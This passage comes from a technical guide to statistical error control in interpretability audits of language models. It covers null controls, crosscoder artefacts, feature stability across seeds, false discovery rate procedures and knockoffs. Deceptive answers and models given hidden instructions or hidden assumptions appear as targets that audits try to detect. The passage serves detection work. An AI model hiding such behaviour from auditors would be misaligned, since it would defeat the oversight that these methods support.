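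Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network a very low bar. A trained network differs from a random one in almost every way, so a feature that passes this test depends on training somehow but may have nothing to do with deception. The control is also of little use for steering, because a random network writes gibberish with or without steering.

### When several explanations fit equally well

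Méloux and colleagues trace these artefacts to a deeper problem, which is that the data researchers can record from a network often fit more than one explanation of it. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests through two pathways, A and B, either of which would be enough. A search for a small part of the network that reproduces the refusals might return A with one seed and B with another. Both explanations fit, and both would beat a random network.

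In their formal version, an explanation *e* predicts the answers to a set of queries *q* about the network, such as what happens to the output when someone removes a feature. Its risk is its average error over those queries:

*L*(*e*) = E[ *D*(true answer to *q*, answer from *e*) ]

where *D* measures the size of an error. The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest risk. In the example, A and B tie. More data would measure their risks more precisely without separating them. A multiple-testing correction would not help either, because it only demands stronger evidence that an explanation beats chance, and both explanations already do.

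Better queries can distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. If removing either A or B alone leaves the refusals intact, but removing both stops them, the researcher has learned that there are two pathways. Méloux and colleagues also suggest restricting the kinds of explanation allowed and reporting all the explanations that fit.

How much this matters for an audit depends on what the auditor claims. Removing one feature has a well-defined effect on the model's output, and Méloux and colleagues accept that researchers can identify that effect. They do not accept that a component with a large effect is where the mechanism is located. An auditor can therefore report that turning down a certain feature makes Qwen discuss Tiananmen Square, but has much weaker grounds for calling that feature Qwen's censorship mechanism.

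### A model compared with itself

A null control for tools that compare two models is to give them the same model twice. Google DeepMind used this control in 2026 to test what it calls diffing agents, which are language models that look for differences in behaviour by sending prompts to model A and model B. Each agent has ten turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical, to look for evidence against this "at the 5 percent significance level", and to report no difference if it finds no evidence that holds up.

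The researchers ran 50 investigations per pair of models, each from a different starting prompt, and nearly all ended with a finding. One finding was that Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the hero Elias Thorne when asked for a story about someone in a brave profession, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the names. The findings they spot-checked held up.

When the two models were identical, every reported difference was false. Google DeepMind describes the false positive rate in this test as generally low and expects more work on the agent to lower it further. Fifty investigations measure the rate only roughly. Even if none had produced a false finding, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. But an agent with a 5% rate would produce two or three false findings in 50 investigations, so if a pair of different models yields nearly 50 findings, false positives at that rate would account for only a few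 of them.

The agent can't properly apply a 5% significance level, though, because it only has tools for sending messages and ending the investigation, and it chooses its hypothesis after seeing the answers. In an invented example, a trait such as a cheerful opening appears in half of all answers from both models. With five answers from each, the chance that the trait appears in all of one model's answers and none of the other's is 1 in 512. If the agent notices 100 independent traits like this, the chance that at least one perfectly separates the models is about 18%. A second set of ten answers would almost always expose the mistake, since the chance of the same trait separating the models again in the same direction is 1 in 1,024.

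Google DeepMind proposes using one agent run to generate a hypothesis and a separate run to validate it. It expects this to cut false positives substantially but has not reported a test. Kempf and colleagues already do something similar when they score their hypotheses on 500 new prompts. Using new data matters more than using a new agent, because a second agent that read the same ten answers would find the same coincidence.

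Comparing a model with itself can reveal when a tool reports differences that don't exist, but not when it misdescribes a real one. To measure misdescription, the researchers gave one of two otherwise identical models a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French, that applied only when the prompt met some condition. The agent was much better at identifying the behaviour than the condition. For example, when a model changed its Python indentation only for prompts that mentioned an animal, the agent reported that the change applied generally.

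One finding from these tests is hard to classify. The hidden instruction was to use British English when a prompt contained spelling errors, but the agent reported that one model avoided the name Gemini when asked about it. That could be a coincidence or a side effect of another instruction, which told the model never to reveal its hidden prompt.

A low false positive rate also does not measure what a tool misses. Google DeepMind's agent found several true differences in a model that had been trained to assume its user is a woman, but it missed the assumption itself. Kempf and colleagues' methods had also missed it in their own test.

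### Crosscoder features that only seem exclusive

The control would be useful for crosscoders too, but it would miss one of their best-known artefacts. Minder and colleagues traced the false exclusives in their Gemma comparison to two artefacts of the sparsity penalty, which charges each feature its strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions:

*f*(*x*) · (‖*d*ᵇᵃˢᵉ‖ + ‖*d*ᶜʰᵃᵗ‖)

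In the first, complete shrinkage, a concept contributes less in the base model, so shrinking *d*ᵇᵃˢᵉ to zero reduces the sparsity penalty more than it increases the reconstruction error. The concept then remains in the part of the base model's activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

In the second, latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one concept into a chat feature and one or more base features. If it uses two features, each with the original strength, their penalties are *f*(*x*)‖*d*ᶜʰᵃᵗ‖ and *f*(*x*)‖*d*ᵇᵃˢᵉ‖. These add up to the penalty for one shared feature, so the penalty does not discourage the split. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

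To detect these artefacts, they developed latent scaling. It takes a feature's direction in the chat model and finds the multiple β that best explains the base model's activations *h*ᵇᵃˢᵉ:

βᵇᵃˢᵉ = the β that minimises Σ ‖β · *f*(*x*ᵢ) · *d*ᶜʰᵃᵗ − *h*ᵇᵃˢᵉ(*x*ᵢ)‖²

They compute βᶜʰᵃᵗ the same way and take the ratio ν = βᵇᵃˢᵉ/βᶜʰᵃᵗ. A ratio near 0 suggests that the feature really is specific to the chat model, while a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally.

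To find out which artefact is responsible, they repeat the calculation on two parts of the activations. A high ratio in the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct points to shrinkage, and a high ratio in the part it did reconstruct points to decoupling. They call a feature chat-specific if the first ratio is below 0.2 and the second is below 0.5. Most of the standard crosscoder's exclusive features failed this test.

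The researchers also computed the ratios for a sample of shared features. These features should be in both models, so their ratios approximate a null distribution. For the standard crosscoder, many "exclusive" features had reconstruction ratios in the same range as the shared ones.

A variant called BatchTopK largely solves the problem. It drops the penalty, so nothing pushes a direction towards zero. Instead, it keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text, so splitting a concept into two features uses two of those places instead of one. Its exclusive features did not overlap with the shared ones on the reconstruction ratio and showed little sign of shrinkage.

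Minder and colleagues then checked whether the exclusive features affected behaviour. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's. With BatchTopK, the half of the features that looked most exclusive closed about 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of the answer, while the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the features that looked most exclusive did no better than the rest, but ranking them by latent scaling produced a set almost as effective as BatchTopK's.

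These experiments covered the middle layers of small models. Latent scaling also can't show whether the chat model learned a concept from scratch or now uses an old one in new situations, and an auditor might care about that difference.

If Minder and colleagues had given the standard crosscoder the same model twice, they would probably have seen some decoupling but no complete shrinkage. Shrinkage requires a concept to contribute less in one model than in the other, and in identical models the contributions are equal. A clean result from that control would therefore have given false reassurance about shrinkage in comparisons between different models.

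### A retrained dictionary

An auditor can also retrain the dictionary with a different seed, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did, and see which features reappear. This isn't strictly a null control, because the real features are still there to find.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in several models the features that mattered most to the model were less stable across runs than other features. They ranked features by how much worse the model predicted text when they removed each one. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

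The cause is a small set of extremely large activations that many language models produce, often regardless of the input. In the middle layers that Delisle and Tan examined, between 70% and 99.9% of the variation lay along a single direction. An autoencoder limited to a fixed number of features can rebuild this direction from many different combinations, and each training run settles on a different one. The features in a combination also point partly in other directions, but those parts cancel out. Removing one feature upsets the cancellation and damages the model's predictions, so the feature looks important.

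An audit that ranks features by the damage their removal causes could therefore put artefacts at the top. To address this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training the autoencoder and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

A feature that doesn't reappear in another run isn't necessarily false. Delisle and Tan cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that individual features often change between runs while the subspaces they span mostly stay the same. Two dictionaries can thus describe the same content with different sets of directions. Scores can also vary when the dictionary is fixed. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin re-ran standard quality metrics on the same autoencoder with new seeds and found them noisier than researchers had assumed.

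A feature that returns on every seed may still not be real. Complete shrinkage comes from the training penalty, so it could well affect the same concept each time. Checks for returning features and checks for false exclusives can also favour opposite designs. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty on feature strength to their GPT-2 autoencoders, the share of top features that returned rose from 6% to 95%, but a similar penalty creates false exclusives in crosscoders. With BatchTopK, which Minder and colleagues recommend, the share was only 17.5% in GPT-2. It was 72.5% in Gemma 2 2B, the model they studied, so their results are probably less affected by features that fail to return.

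### Turning null runs into p-values

Once an auditor has scores from null runs, the calculation is simple. If *B* null runs each give one score for a flag, then

*p* = (1 + number of null scores at least as large as the flag's) / (1 + *B*)

If four of 999 null scores are at least as large as the flag's, *p* is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. The added 1s count the flag's own score. If the null hypothesis is true, that score comes from the same distribution as the others and is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The chance that *p* is 0.05 or less is then at most 5%, as it should be. Without the added 1s, a flag that beat every null score would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of runs can justify.

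The smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + *B*), and this becomes a serious limit when there are many flags. In the running example, suppose that the auditor wants a false discovery rate of at most 10% among 10,000 flags. Under Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, a flag that is the only discovery needs a p-value of at most 0.10/10,000, or 0.00001, and so at least 99,999 null draws. The requirement is looser when many flags pass together:

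| Null draws per flag | Smallest possible p-value | Fewest flags that can pass together |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.048 | 4,762 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 9,999 | 0.0001 | 10 |
| 99,999 | 0.00001 | 1 |

With 20 draws, as in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, the auditor in the example could not confirm any of the 100 real flags unless thousands of others passed too. With 999 draws, the auditor could confirm real flags, but only if nearly all of them beat every null score. About ten of the 9,900 false flags would also beat every null score by luck.

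Whether 99,999 draws are practical depends on the control. A computer can easily shuffle labels that many times, but training an autoencoder on a random network takes much longer. Each autoencoder in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* took about 12 hours to train on one high-end chip, so training 99,999 at that rate would take about 137 years.

### Pooling null scores across features

Auditors can get around this limit by pooling null scores across features. One null run of a dictionary with 65,536 features gives 65,536 null scores, so two runs give 131,072. If the auditor compares each flagged feature's score with the whole pool, two runs can produce p-values below 0.00001. Pooling is almost the only option with random networks, because a feature in the trained model's dictionary has no particular counterpart in the random network's dictionary.

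Pooling also assumes that all features have the same distribution of scores when there is nothing to find. This is often wrong. A feature that fires on only a few answers has a noisier average than one that fires on hundreds, so its null scores are more spread out.

Suppose that none of 10,000 flags is real, and that the null scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for 9,000 quiet features and 3 for 1,000 noisy ones. A flag then needs a score of about 7 to get a pooled p-value of 0.001. The true probability of scoring that high is 0.01 for a noisy feature, ten times what the p-value implies, and practically zero for a quiet one. The auditor can expect ten false flags at this threshold, which is the right total for 10,000 tests, but all ten will be noisy features. A real problem in a quiet feature would have to be very large to pass the threshold.

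When the null runs allow it, as with shuffled labels, the auditor can divide each feature's score by the standard deviation of its own null scores before pooling. Otherwise, the auditor can pool only among features that fire about equally often. Neither method makes the scores within a run independent of each other. If correlated features cross a threshold together in one null run, as in Kanduri and colleagues' simulations, that run will distort the whole pool. Two runs may supply 131,000 scores, but they provide only two observations of how much the tool's output varies between runs.

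## Choosing a cut-off with false discovery rate methods

Once every flag has a p-value from the null runs, the auditor has to decide how small it must be for the flag to count as a finding. In the running example, a cut-off of 0.05 let through 495 false flags, while a cut-off of 0.05 divided by the number of tests excluded nearly all the real ones. False discovery rate methods set the cut-off between these extremes, depending on how many small p-values the audit produces.

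### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

The procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg proposed takes *m* p-values and a target *q*, which is the highest FDR the auditor will tolerate:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at each rank *i* with the threshold *i* · *q*/*m*.
3. Find the largest rank *k* whose p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Accept the flags at ranks 1 to *k*.

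Here it is on ten invented p-values with a target of 10%:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Passes its threshold | Adjusted p-value | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | 0.010 | yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | 0.040 | yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | yes | 0.040 | yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | no | 0.096 | yes |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.05 | yes | 0.096 | yes |
| 6 | 0.074 | 0.06 | no | 0.123 | no |
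| 7 | 0.210 | 0.07 | no | 0.300 | no |
| 8 | 0.380 | 0.08 | no | 0.475 | no |
| 9 | 0.620 | 0.09 | no | 0.689 | no |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.10 | no | 0.900 | no |

The flag at rank 4 misses its own threshold, but the auditor accepts it because the flag at rank 5 passes. A flag's adjusted p-value is the lowest target at which the procedure would accept it. To compute it, the auditor multiplies the p-value by *m*/*i* and then lowers the result to match any smaller result further down the table. If the auditor had instead divided the 10% level by the number of tests, the threshold for every flag would have been 0.01 and only two flags would have passed.

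Benjamini and Hochberg applied the procedure to 15 comparisons of deaths and other events from a trial of two treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. Dividing the 5% level by the number of tests left three significant differences, which did not include the reduction in deaths (p = 0.0095). Their procedure, also at the 5% level, found four, including the reduction in deaths.

The reasoning behind the thresholds is short. If the auditor accepts every flag with a p-value of at most *t*, each false flag gets in with probability *t*, so on average there are at most *m* · *t* false flags. Dividing by the number of flags accepted, *R*(*t*), gives a cautious estimate of the false discovery proportion:

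estimated FDP = *m* · *t* / *R*(*t*)

The procedure picks the cut-off that accepts the most flags while keeping this estimate at or below *q*. In the table, the cut-off is 0.048 and the estimate is 10 × 0.048/5, or 9.6%.

The auditor chooses *t* after seeing the p-values, which could make the estimate too optimistic, but independence between the p-values prevents this. For one false flag, with all the other p-values held fixed, let *k* be the number of flags the procedure would accept if this flag's p-value were zero. The procedure accepts the flag exactly when its p-value is at most *kq*/*m*, and it then accepts *k* flags in total. If the p-values are independent, *k* doesn't depend on this flag's p-value, so the probability of accepting the flag is *kq*/*m*. An accepted false flag adds 1/*k* to the FDP, so its average contribution is *kq*/*m* × 1/*k* = *q*/*m*. With *m*₀ false flags, the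 FDR is *m*₀*q*/*m*, which is never above *q*.

### When features are correlated

Features that fire together tend to have small p-values together, so *k* carries information about each flag's own p-value. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency*, proved that the procedure still controls the FDR under a form of positive dependence. Roughly, the condition is that a higher score for one false flag never makes high scores for other flags less likely. For one-sided tests whose scores jointly follow a normal distribution, this condition holds if no false flag's score is negatively correlated with any other flag's score.

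A feature dictionary could easily break this condition. Some autoencoders keep only a fixed number of features active, so features compete for places, and one may fire mainly where a similar one does not. For cases like this, Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that the procedure controls the FDR under any dependence at all if the auditor first divides the target by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*

For ten tests the sum is about 2.9, and only the first flag in the table would pass the cut-off. For 10,000 tests it is about 9.8, so a 10% target becomes roughly 1%.

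This is a lot to give up for protection against an unlikely case. When every null hypothesis is true, the worst possible dependence between tests can raise the probability of a false discovery by the same factor of 9.8, but Benjamini and Yekutieli call the distribution that does so "quite bizarre" and say it rarely occurs in practice. The uncorrected procedure seems a reasonable default for an audit, provided the auditor also runs it on data with shuffled labels and checks how often it accepts anything.

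### What a 10% target costs

To see how many real flags survive, suppose that the tests in the running example are one-sided and that their scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. False flags then have an average score of 0. A test with 80% power at the 0.05 level implies an average of about 2.49 for real flags. For a large number of independent tests, the cut-off settles near the value of *t* that solves

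10,000 · *t* = 0.10 × [9,900 · *t* + 100 · Φ(2.49 − *z*ₜ)]

where *z*ₜ is the score with a p-value of *t*, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a given point. The bracket is the expected number of accepted flags, false ones first. The solution is a cut-off of about 0.00014, or a score of 3.63, which most real flags do not reach.

The table shows what happens when the auditor relaxes the target or collects more data for each test:

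| FDR target | Data per test | Real flags accepted (of 100) | False flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | original | 13 | 1 or 2 |
| 20% | original | 22 | 5 |
| 50% | original | 45 | 44 |
| 10% | doubled | 62 | 7 |
| 10% | four times as much | 97 | 11 |

A 10% false discovery rate target gives the auditor a list with few false flags, but it omits 87 of the 100 real problems. Relaxing the target to 50% still misses more than half of them, and reviewers then spend as much time on false flags as on real ones. Collecting four times as much data doubles the average score of the real problems and recovers nearly all of them at the 10% target. An auditor who wants to find more real problems should therefore gather better evidence for each flag before accepting a looser cut-off.

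The correction for arbitrary dependence also loses fewer real flags when there is more data. With the original data, it would keep only one or two real flags, fewer than a cut-off of 0.05 divided by the number of tests would keep. With four times the data, it would keep about 89 real flags and about one false flag.

Some tests, such as steering, need separate runs for every flag, so collecting four times the data for all 10,000 may take too many runs. The auditor can instead retest only the 575 flags that passed at 0.05, using as much fresh data per flag as in the first test. Applying the 10% target to the new p-values alone would accept about 43 real flags and 4 false ones, for less than 6% more testing. The new data must be independent of the old, or false flags that passed the first test by chance will be more likely to pass the second.

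More data only helps against chance, however, and may make an artefact of the tool look more significant.

### Estimating how many flags are false

The procedure's actual FDR is *m*₀*q*/*m*, so it is stricter than necessary when many flags are real. An auditor who knew the share of true null hypotheses, π₀ = *m*₀/*m*, could use *q*/π₀ as the target and still keep the FDR at *q*. The statistician John Storey proposed estimating this share from the large p-values, nearly all of which come from false flags. *Bon-EV*, a paper on a related procedure, gives the formula as

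π̂₀ = (number of p-values above λ) / ((1 − λ) · *m*)

If every flag were false, a fraction 1 − λ of the p-values would be above λ, and the estimate would be about 1. Storey chose λ to minimise the error of the resulting FDR estimates. Researchers also choose λ by eye. For example, *In Depth Characterization of the Promoter Proximal Proteome of Single Copy Locus*, a study of proteins near a gene, set λ at 0.4 because the histogram of p-values was flat beyond that point.

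In the running example, about 4,951 p-values would be above 0.5, which gives an estimate of 0.99. Dividing the target by 0.99 barely changes it. The method helps much more when, say, half the features have changed, because it then nearly doubles the target.

The estimate is too imprecise for the auditor to know how many real flags to expect. Even with independent tests, its standard error here is about 0.01, so an estimate of 0.99 is compatible with anything from no real flags to nearly 300. Correlated features would make it even less precise.

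Combining the estimate with the p-values gives each flag a q-value, the lowest estimated FDR at which the auditor would accept it:

*q*ᵢ = the smallest value of π̂₀ · *m* · *t* / *R*(*t*) over all cut-offs *t* ≥ *p*ᵢ

A reviewer can then read off the accepted flags at any target, without choosing one in advance. In the table of ten p-values, two are above 0.5, so π̂₀ is 2/(0.5 × 10), or 0.4. The flag at rank 6 gets a q-value of 0.049, and a reviewer using a 10% target now accepts six flags instead of five. With so few tests, though, that extra discovery depends on an estimate made from two p-values.

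People can misread a q-value of 0.10 as a 10% chance that the flag is false. It actually describes the whole group of flags with evidence at least as strong, and the weakest members of that group are more likely to be false than the strongest. The local false discovery rate, introduced by the statistician Bradley Efron, applies to a single flag with score *z*:

local FDR(*z*) = π₀ · *f*₀(*z*) / *f*(*z*)

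Here *f*₀ is the distribution of scores for false flags and *f* is the distribution for all flags together. In the running example, both are known:

| p-value of the flag | Probability that it is false |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97% |
| 0.001 | 50% |
| 0.00014 (the cut-off for a 10% FDR) | 21% |
| 0.0000034 | 3% |

A flag that only just makes the list therefore has about a one in five chance of being false, even though about 90% of the flags on the list are real. The local false discovery rate is more useful than the overall rate for deciding whether to investigate a particular flag.

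The local rate is also harder to obtain. *MultipleTesting.com*, which presents a correction tool for biologists, notes that the local rate requires estimates of both π₀ and the distribution of real effects, which are difficult to make precisely. In a real audit with 100 real flags, only about 14 scores would lie beyond the cut-off, which is very little data for estimating *f* where it matters most.

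### Harmless findings that hide false alarms

An FDR target treats every accepted flag as equally important. Suppose an audit accepts 1,000 flags with an FDP of 10%, and the 900 real ones are all harmless, such as changes in how a model formats tables. If the 100 false flags are all in the safety-relevant group, every safety-relevant flag on the list is wrong, even though 90% of the list is correct.

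The harmless findings also loosen the cut-off for everything else. Suppose the running example has 900 harmless findings in addition to its 10,000 flags, all with strong enough evidence to pass. At a 10% target, the cut-off rises from 0.00014 to about 0.0096. The auditor then accepts about 56 of the 100 real safety flags, but also about 96 false ones. The FDP is still only about 9% over the full list, but it is 63% among the safety flags.

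Running the procedure separately on the safety-relevant flags restores the original result of 13 real flags and one or two false ones. Benjamini and Yekutieli point out that controlling the FDR within each family of tests also controls it overall, as long as the families are large and contain some real findings.

That condition matters if an auditor divides the flags into many topics. With 50 topics that contain no real findings and a 10% target for each, about five topics will produce at least one false discovery. The auditor must also define the groups without looking at the p-values. If the groups are based on automatic labels, labeling mistakes will put some flags in the wrong groups.

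A less drastic option is to give each flag a weight for its importance. The auditor accepts the flags up to the largest rank *k* at which

*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ *q* × (total weight of the first *k* flags) / (total weight of all flags)

This limits the expected share of weight that belongs to false flags, so harmless findings earn less room for mistakes. In the enlarged example, the results among the safety flags are:

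| Weight of a harmless finding | Real safety flags accepted | False safety flags accepted | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 96 | 63% |
| 0.1 | 30 | 13 | 30% |
| 0 (separate groups) | 13 | 1 or 2 | 10% |

The first row has the highest recall, and some auditors might prefer it because a missed harm can be far worse than a wasted review. They should still choose that error rate openly for the safety group, since otherwise the group's rate depends on how many formatting features happened to change.

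Weights can also reflect how likely a flag is to be real. The auditor gives flags weights that average 1, divides each p-value by its weight and applies the ordinary procedure. Suppose that 1,000 of the original 10,000 flags come from features that reappeared when the auditor retrained the dictionary. The auditor gives these a weight of 5 and the rest a weight of about 0.56. If half of the 100 real flags are among the 1,000, the number accepted at a 10% target rises from 13 to about 20. If flags from reappearing features are no more likely to be real than others, the number falls to about 10. The FDR stays under control either way, provided that the weights do not depend on the p-values, but badly chosen weights lower recall.

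### Near-duplicate features

Counting flags is also misleading when a dictionary contains several versions of the same concept. In *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, Carlson (2025) used an autoencoder to compare emails people wrote with and without access to ChatGPT. Three of the features that became more common with ChatGPT all responded to the phrase "I hope this email finds you well".

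Suppose an audit finds ten real concepts, each split into 30 nearly identical features. At a 10% FDP, a list with these 300 real flags can also include about 33 false ones. If the false flags have no duplicates, merging the copies leaves ten real findings and about 33 false ones, so about 77% of the findings are false.

Duplicates of a false flag are an extreme case of the correlated false findings in Kanduri and colleagues' simulations. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses*, a set of mathematical notes, considers *m* copies of one test whose null hypothesis is true. All the p-values are equal, so at a 10% target the procedure accepts every copy in 10% of audits and none in the rest. The FDR is exactly 10%, but Storey's positive false discovery rate, which averages only over audits that accept at least one flag, is 100%.

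The best time to merge duplicates is before testing. An auditor can group features whose directions are almost parallel or that fire on almost the same text, then test each group once. Carlson merged features with the same published description, but this evidently left some duplicates. Merging after the test makes the list easier to read, but the error rate still applies to the individual features rather than the merged groups.

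### Testing autoencoder features on written answers

Carlson's framework illustrates these problems with real data. It tests thousands of autoencoder features on text from economics experiments, using the autoencoder to measure what people wrote rather than studying the autoencoder itself.

The procedure first passes each person's answer through a small Gemma model from Google, with a sparse autoencoder on its twelfth layer. It records a 1 for each feature that fires anywhere in the answer and a 0 for each that does not. It then estimates how much more often each feature fires for people who received the experimental treatment than for those who did not.

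Carlson's framework limits the probability of making *k* or more false discoveries instead of aiming for a low FDR, partly because the FDP in a given study can be far above its average. With *k* = 5 and a 5% level, a researcher can be 95% confident that the list contains at most four false features.

To find the cut-off, a program simulates what the test statistics would look like if the treatment had no effect:

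1. It draws a random multiplier from a bell curve for each person and applies it to that person's contribution to every feature's statistic.
2. It recomputes all the statistics and records the fifth largest.
3. It repeats this many times and uses the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cut-off.

Each person's multiplier is the same for all features, so the simulated statistics keep the correlations between features. The method therefore doesn't need to assume positive dependence or guard against the worst case. If at least five features pass, the program recalculates the cut-off without most of them and checks whether any more pass.

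Carlson re-analysed four experiments from three published studies, and compared the results with those of the stricter rule that allows no false discoveries:

| Experiment | Answers | Features tested | Discoveries, no false ones allowed | Discoveries, up to four allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading an expert's account of inflation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Reading a news article about inflation | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
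| Judging why someone opposed defunding the police | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Writing an email with ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

In the first experiment, some households read that inflation came from pent-up demand after the pandemic. The original researchers sorted the answers into 16 themes by hand and found that mentions of pent-up demand rose by 37.8 percentage points. In Carlson's analysis, a feature for words such as "consumer", "demand" and "spending" rose by almost as much. The original researchers also found fewer mentions of the energy crisis. Carlson found no decline in any energy feature, but several features for the war in Ukraine and for international actors declined, which suggests a broader shift away from foreign causes. Carlson also found increases in features for greed and for Joe Biden taking office, which the original researchers had missed with their hand-made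 themes.

The news-article experiment shows the benefit of allowing a few errors. The strict rule found three features. None had a reliable description, and one was for the word "a" or "an" before "result". The looser rule found 17, including some for supply and demand, which the original study had also reported.

But four possible errors matter much more on a short list. They would be about 2% of the 162 discoveries in the first experiment and 24% of the 17 in the second. A researcher who wants to limit the share of false discoveries can start from a list of *R* features and add the next *n* strongest ones, as long as

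(*k* − 1 + *n*) / (*R* + *n*) ≤ γ

where γ is the highest acceptable FDP. The formula assumes that every added feature is false. With γ = 10%, the researcher could extend the list of 162 to 175 and still be 95% confident that the FDP is at most 10%. The list of 17 would have to be discarded, because four errors already exceed the limit.

To check the method, Carlson randomly assigned fake treatments to answers from the first experiment, so that every discovery was false. Error rates stayed within their limits in every setting except the strict rule with 150 answers, the smallest sample in the simulation. The ChatGPT experiment had even fewer answers, 138, so its 46 discoveries under that rule deserve more caution than the others. In most other settings the method was too conservative, so it probably misses some real effects.

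The statistical guarantee also does not cover the features' descriptions. Language models wrote and scored these much as in Jiralerspong and Bricken's pipeline, but the scoring used a random sample of answers instead of an even mix of matches and non-matches. Carlson calls a feature well interpreted if its description predicts correctly for more than 75% of the sample. This is a weak test for rare features. If a feature fires on 5% of answers, a description that never matches anything will be right 95% of the time. In the ChatGPT experiment, each score is also based on only about 35 answers.

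An auditor could use the same procedure to compare two models' answers to the same prompts, with the model as the treatment. Comparing deceptive answers with honest ones would be less straightforward, because the economists assigned their treatments at random and nobody assigns deception that way. Differences in length or subject between the two groups of answers could therefore mislead the auditor, as they can with shuffled labels.

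## Knockoffs, e-values and audits that run over time

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure suits a study that tests each hypothesis once, on a fixed amount of data, and then ends. Audits of AI models differ in three ways. Features fire together, so one feature can pass a test because of another, and knockoffs help with this. Auditors watch the results come in and use them to decide when to stop, a problem that e-values help with. Developers also keep releasing models, so the list of tests keeps growing, and online error control helps there.

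### Separating a feature from its neighbours

If a model often apologises when it deceives, a feature for apologies will fire more on deceptive answers, and with enough data its p-value will be tiny. But the feature may add no information for an auditor who already knows whether the deception feature fired.

*Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) defines a feature as null if it is independent of the outcome once all the other features are known. Testing features one at a time ignores the other features, so it can accept irrelevant features and miss real ones. For example, suppose two independent features each fire half the time, and the model deceives exactly when one fires without the other. Neither feature alone is correlated with deception, but together they predict it perfectly.

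To test the stricter null hypothesis, a program makes a knockoff of every feature. This is a synthetic copy that keeps the feature's correlations with other features but has no link of its own to the outcome. It must meet two conditions:

- **Exchangeability:** swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.
- **No access to the outcome:** the program makes the knockoffs without looking at the labels.

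If the activations *X* follow a joint bell curve with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the program can draw the knockoffs from a bell curve with

mean *X* − *X*Σ⁻¹*D* and covariance 2*D* − *D*Σ⁻¹*D*

where *D* is a diagonal matrix with one number *s*ⱼ for each feature. The covariance between a feature and its knockoff is the feature's variance minus *s*ⱼ, so a larger *s*ⱼ makes the two easier to tell apart.

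The auditor then fits one model that predicts the outcome from the features and knockoffs together. If βⱼ is the weight on feature *j* and β̃ⱼ is the weight on its knockoff, the test statistic is

*W*ⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

A relevant feature should beat its knockoff and get a large positive *W*. A null feature and its knockoff are interchangeable, so a nonzero *W* is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with *W* at or below −*t* therefore indicates how many null features have *W* at or above *t*. The knockoff+ threshold uses this to set the cut-off:

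τ = the smallest *t* at which (1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

If 40 features have a *W* of at least 0.3 and three have a *W* of −0.3 or below, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40, which just meets a 10% target. The auditor accepts the 40 features, and the FDR is at most 10% however the features are correlated.

The auditor needs no p-values and no assumptions about how the outcome depends on the features, but must know the joint distribution of the features. Candès and colleagues say this shifts "the burden of knowledge". The requirement is reasonable in genetics, where researchers know a lot about how genetic variants occur together. In a re-analysis of a British study of Crohn's disease, the method made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

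Because of the added 1, knockoff+ must accept either no features or at least 1/*q* of them, which is 10 at a 10% target and 20 at a 5% target. An auditor looking for three real features would usually get an empty list.

Duplicate features are also a problem for knockoffs. If two features always fire together in the same proportion, each is null given the other, even if both track deception perfectly. Near-duplicates are not strictly null, but each adds so little information to the other that the test may miss both. Auditors should therefore merge duplicates before using knockoffs, as they should before using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure.

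### Knockoffs for sentiment features

In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (November 2025), Tsogt-Ochir Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to a sparse autoencoder for Pythia-70M to find features that distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones. From a dictionary of 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 review sentences. Enkhbayar then made Gaussian knockoffs for these and fitted a logistic regression to the 512 features and their 512 knockoffs. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed.

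The paper concludes that about 25% of the features it examined carry information about sentiment and 75% are noise or spurious, but neither figure is well supported.

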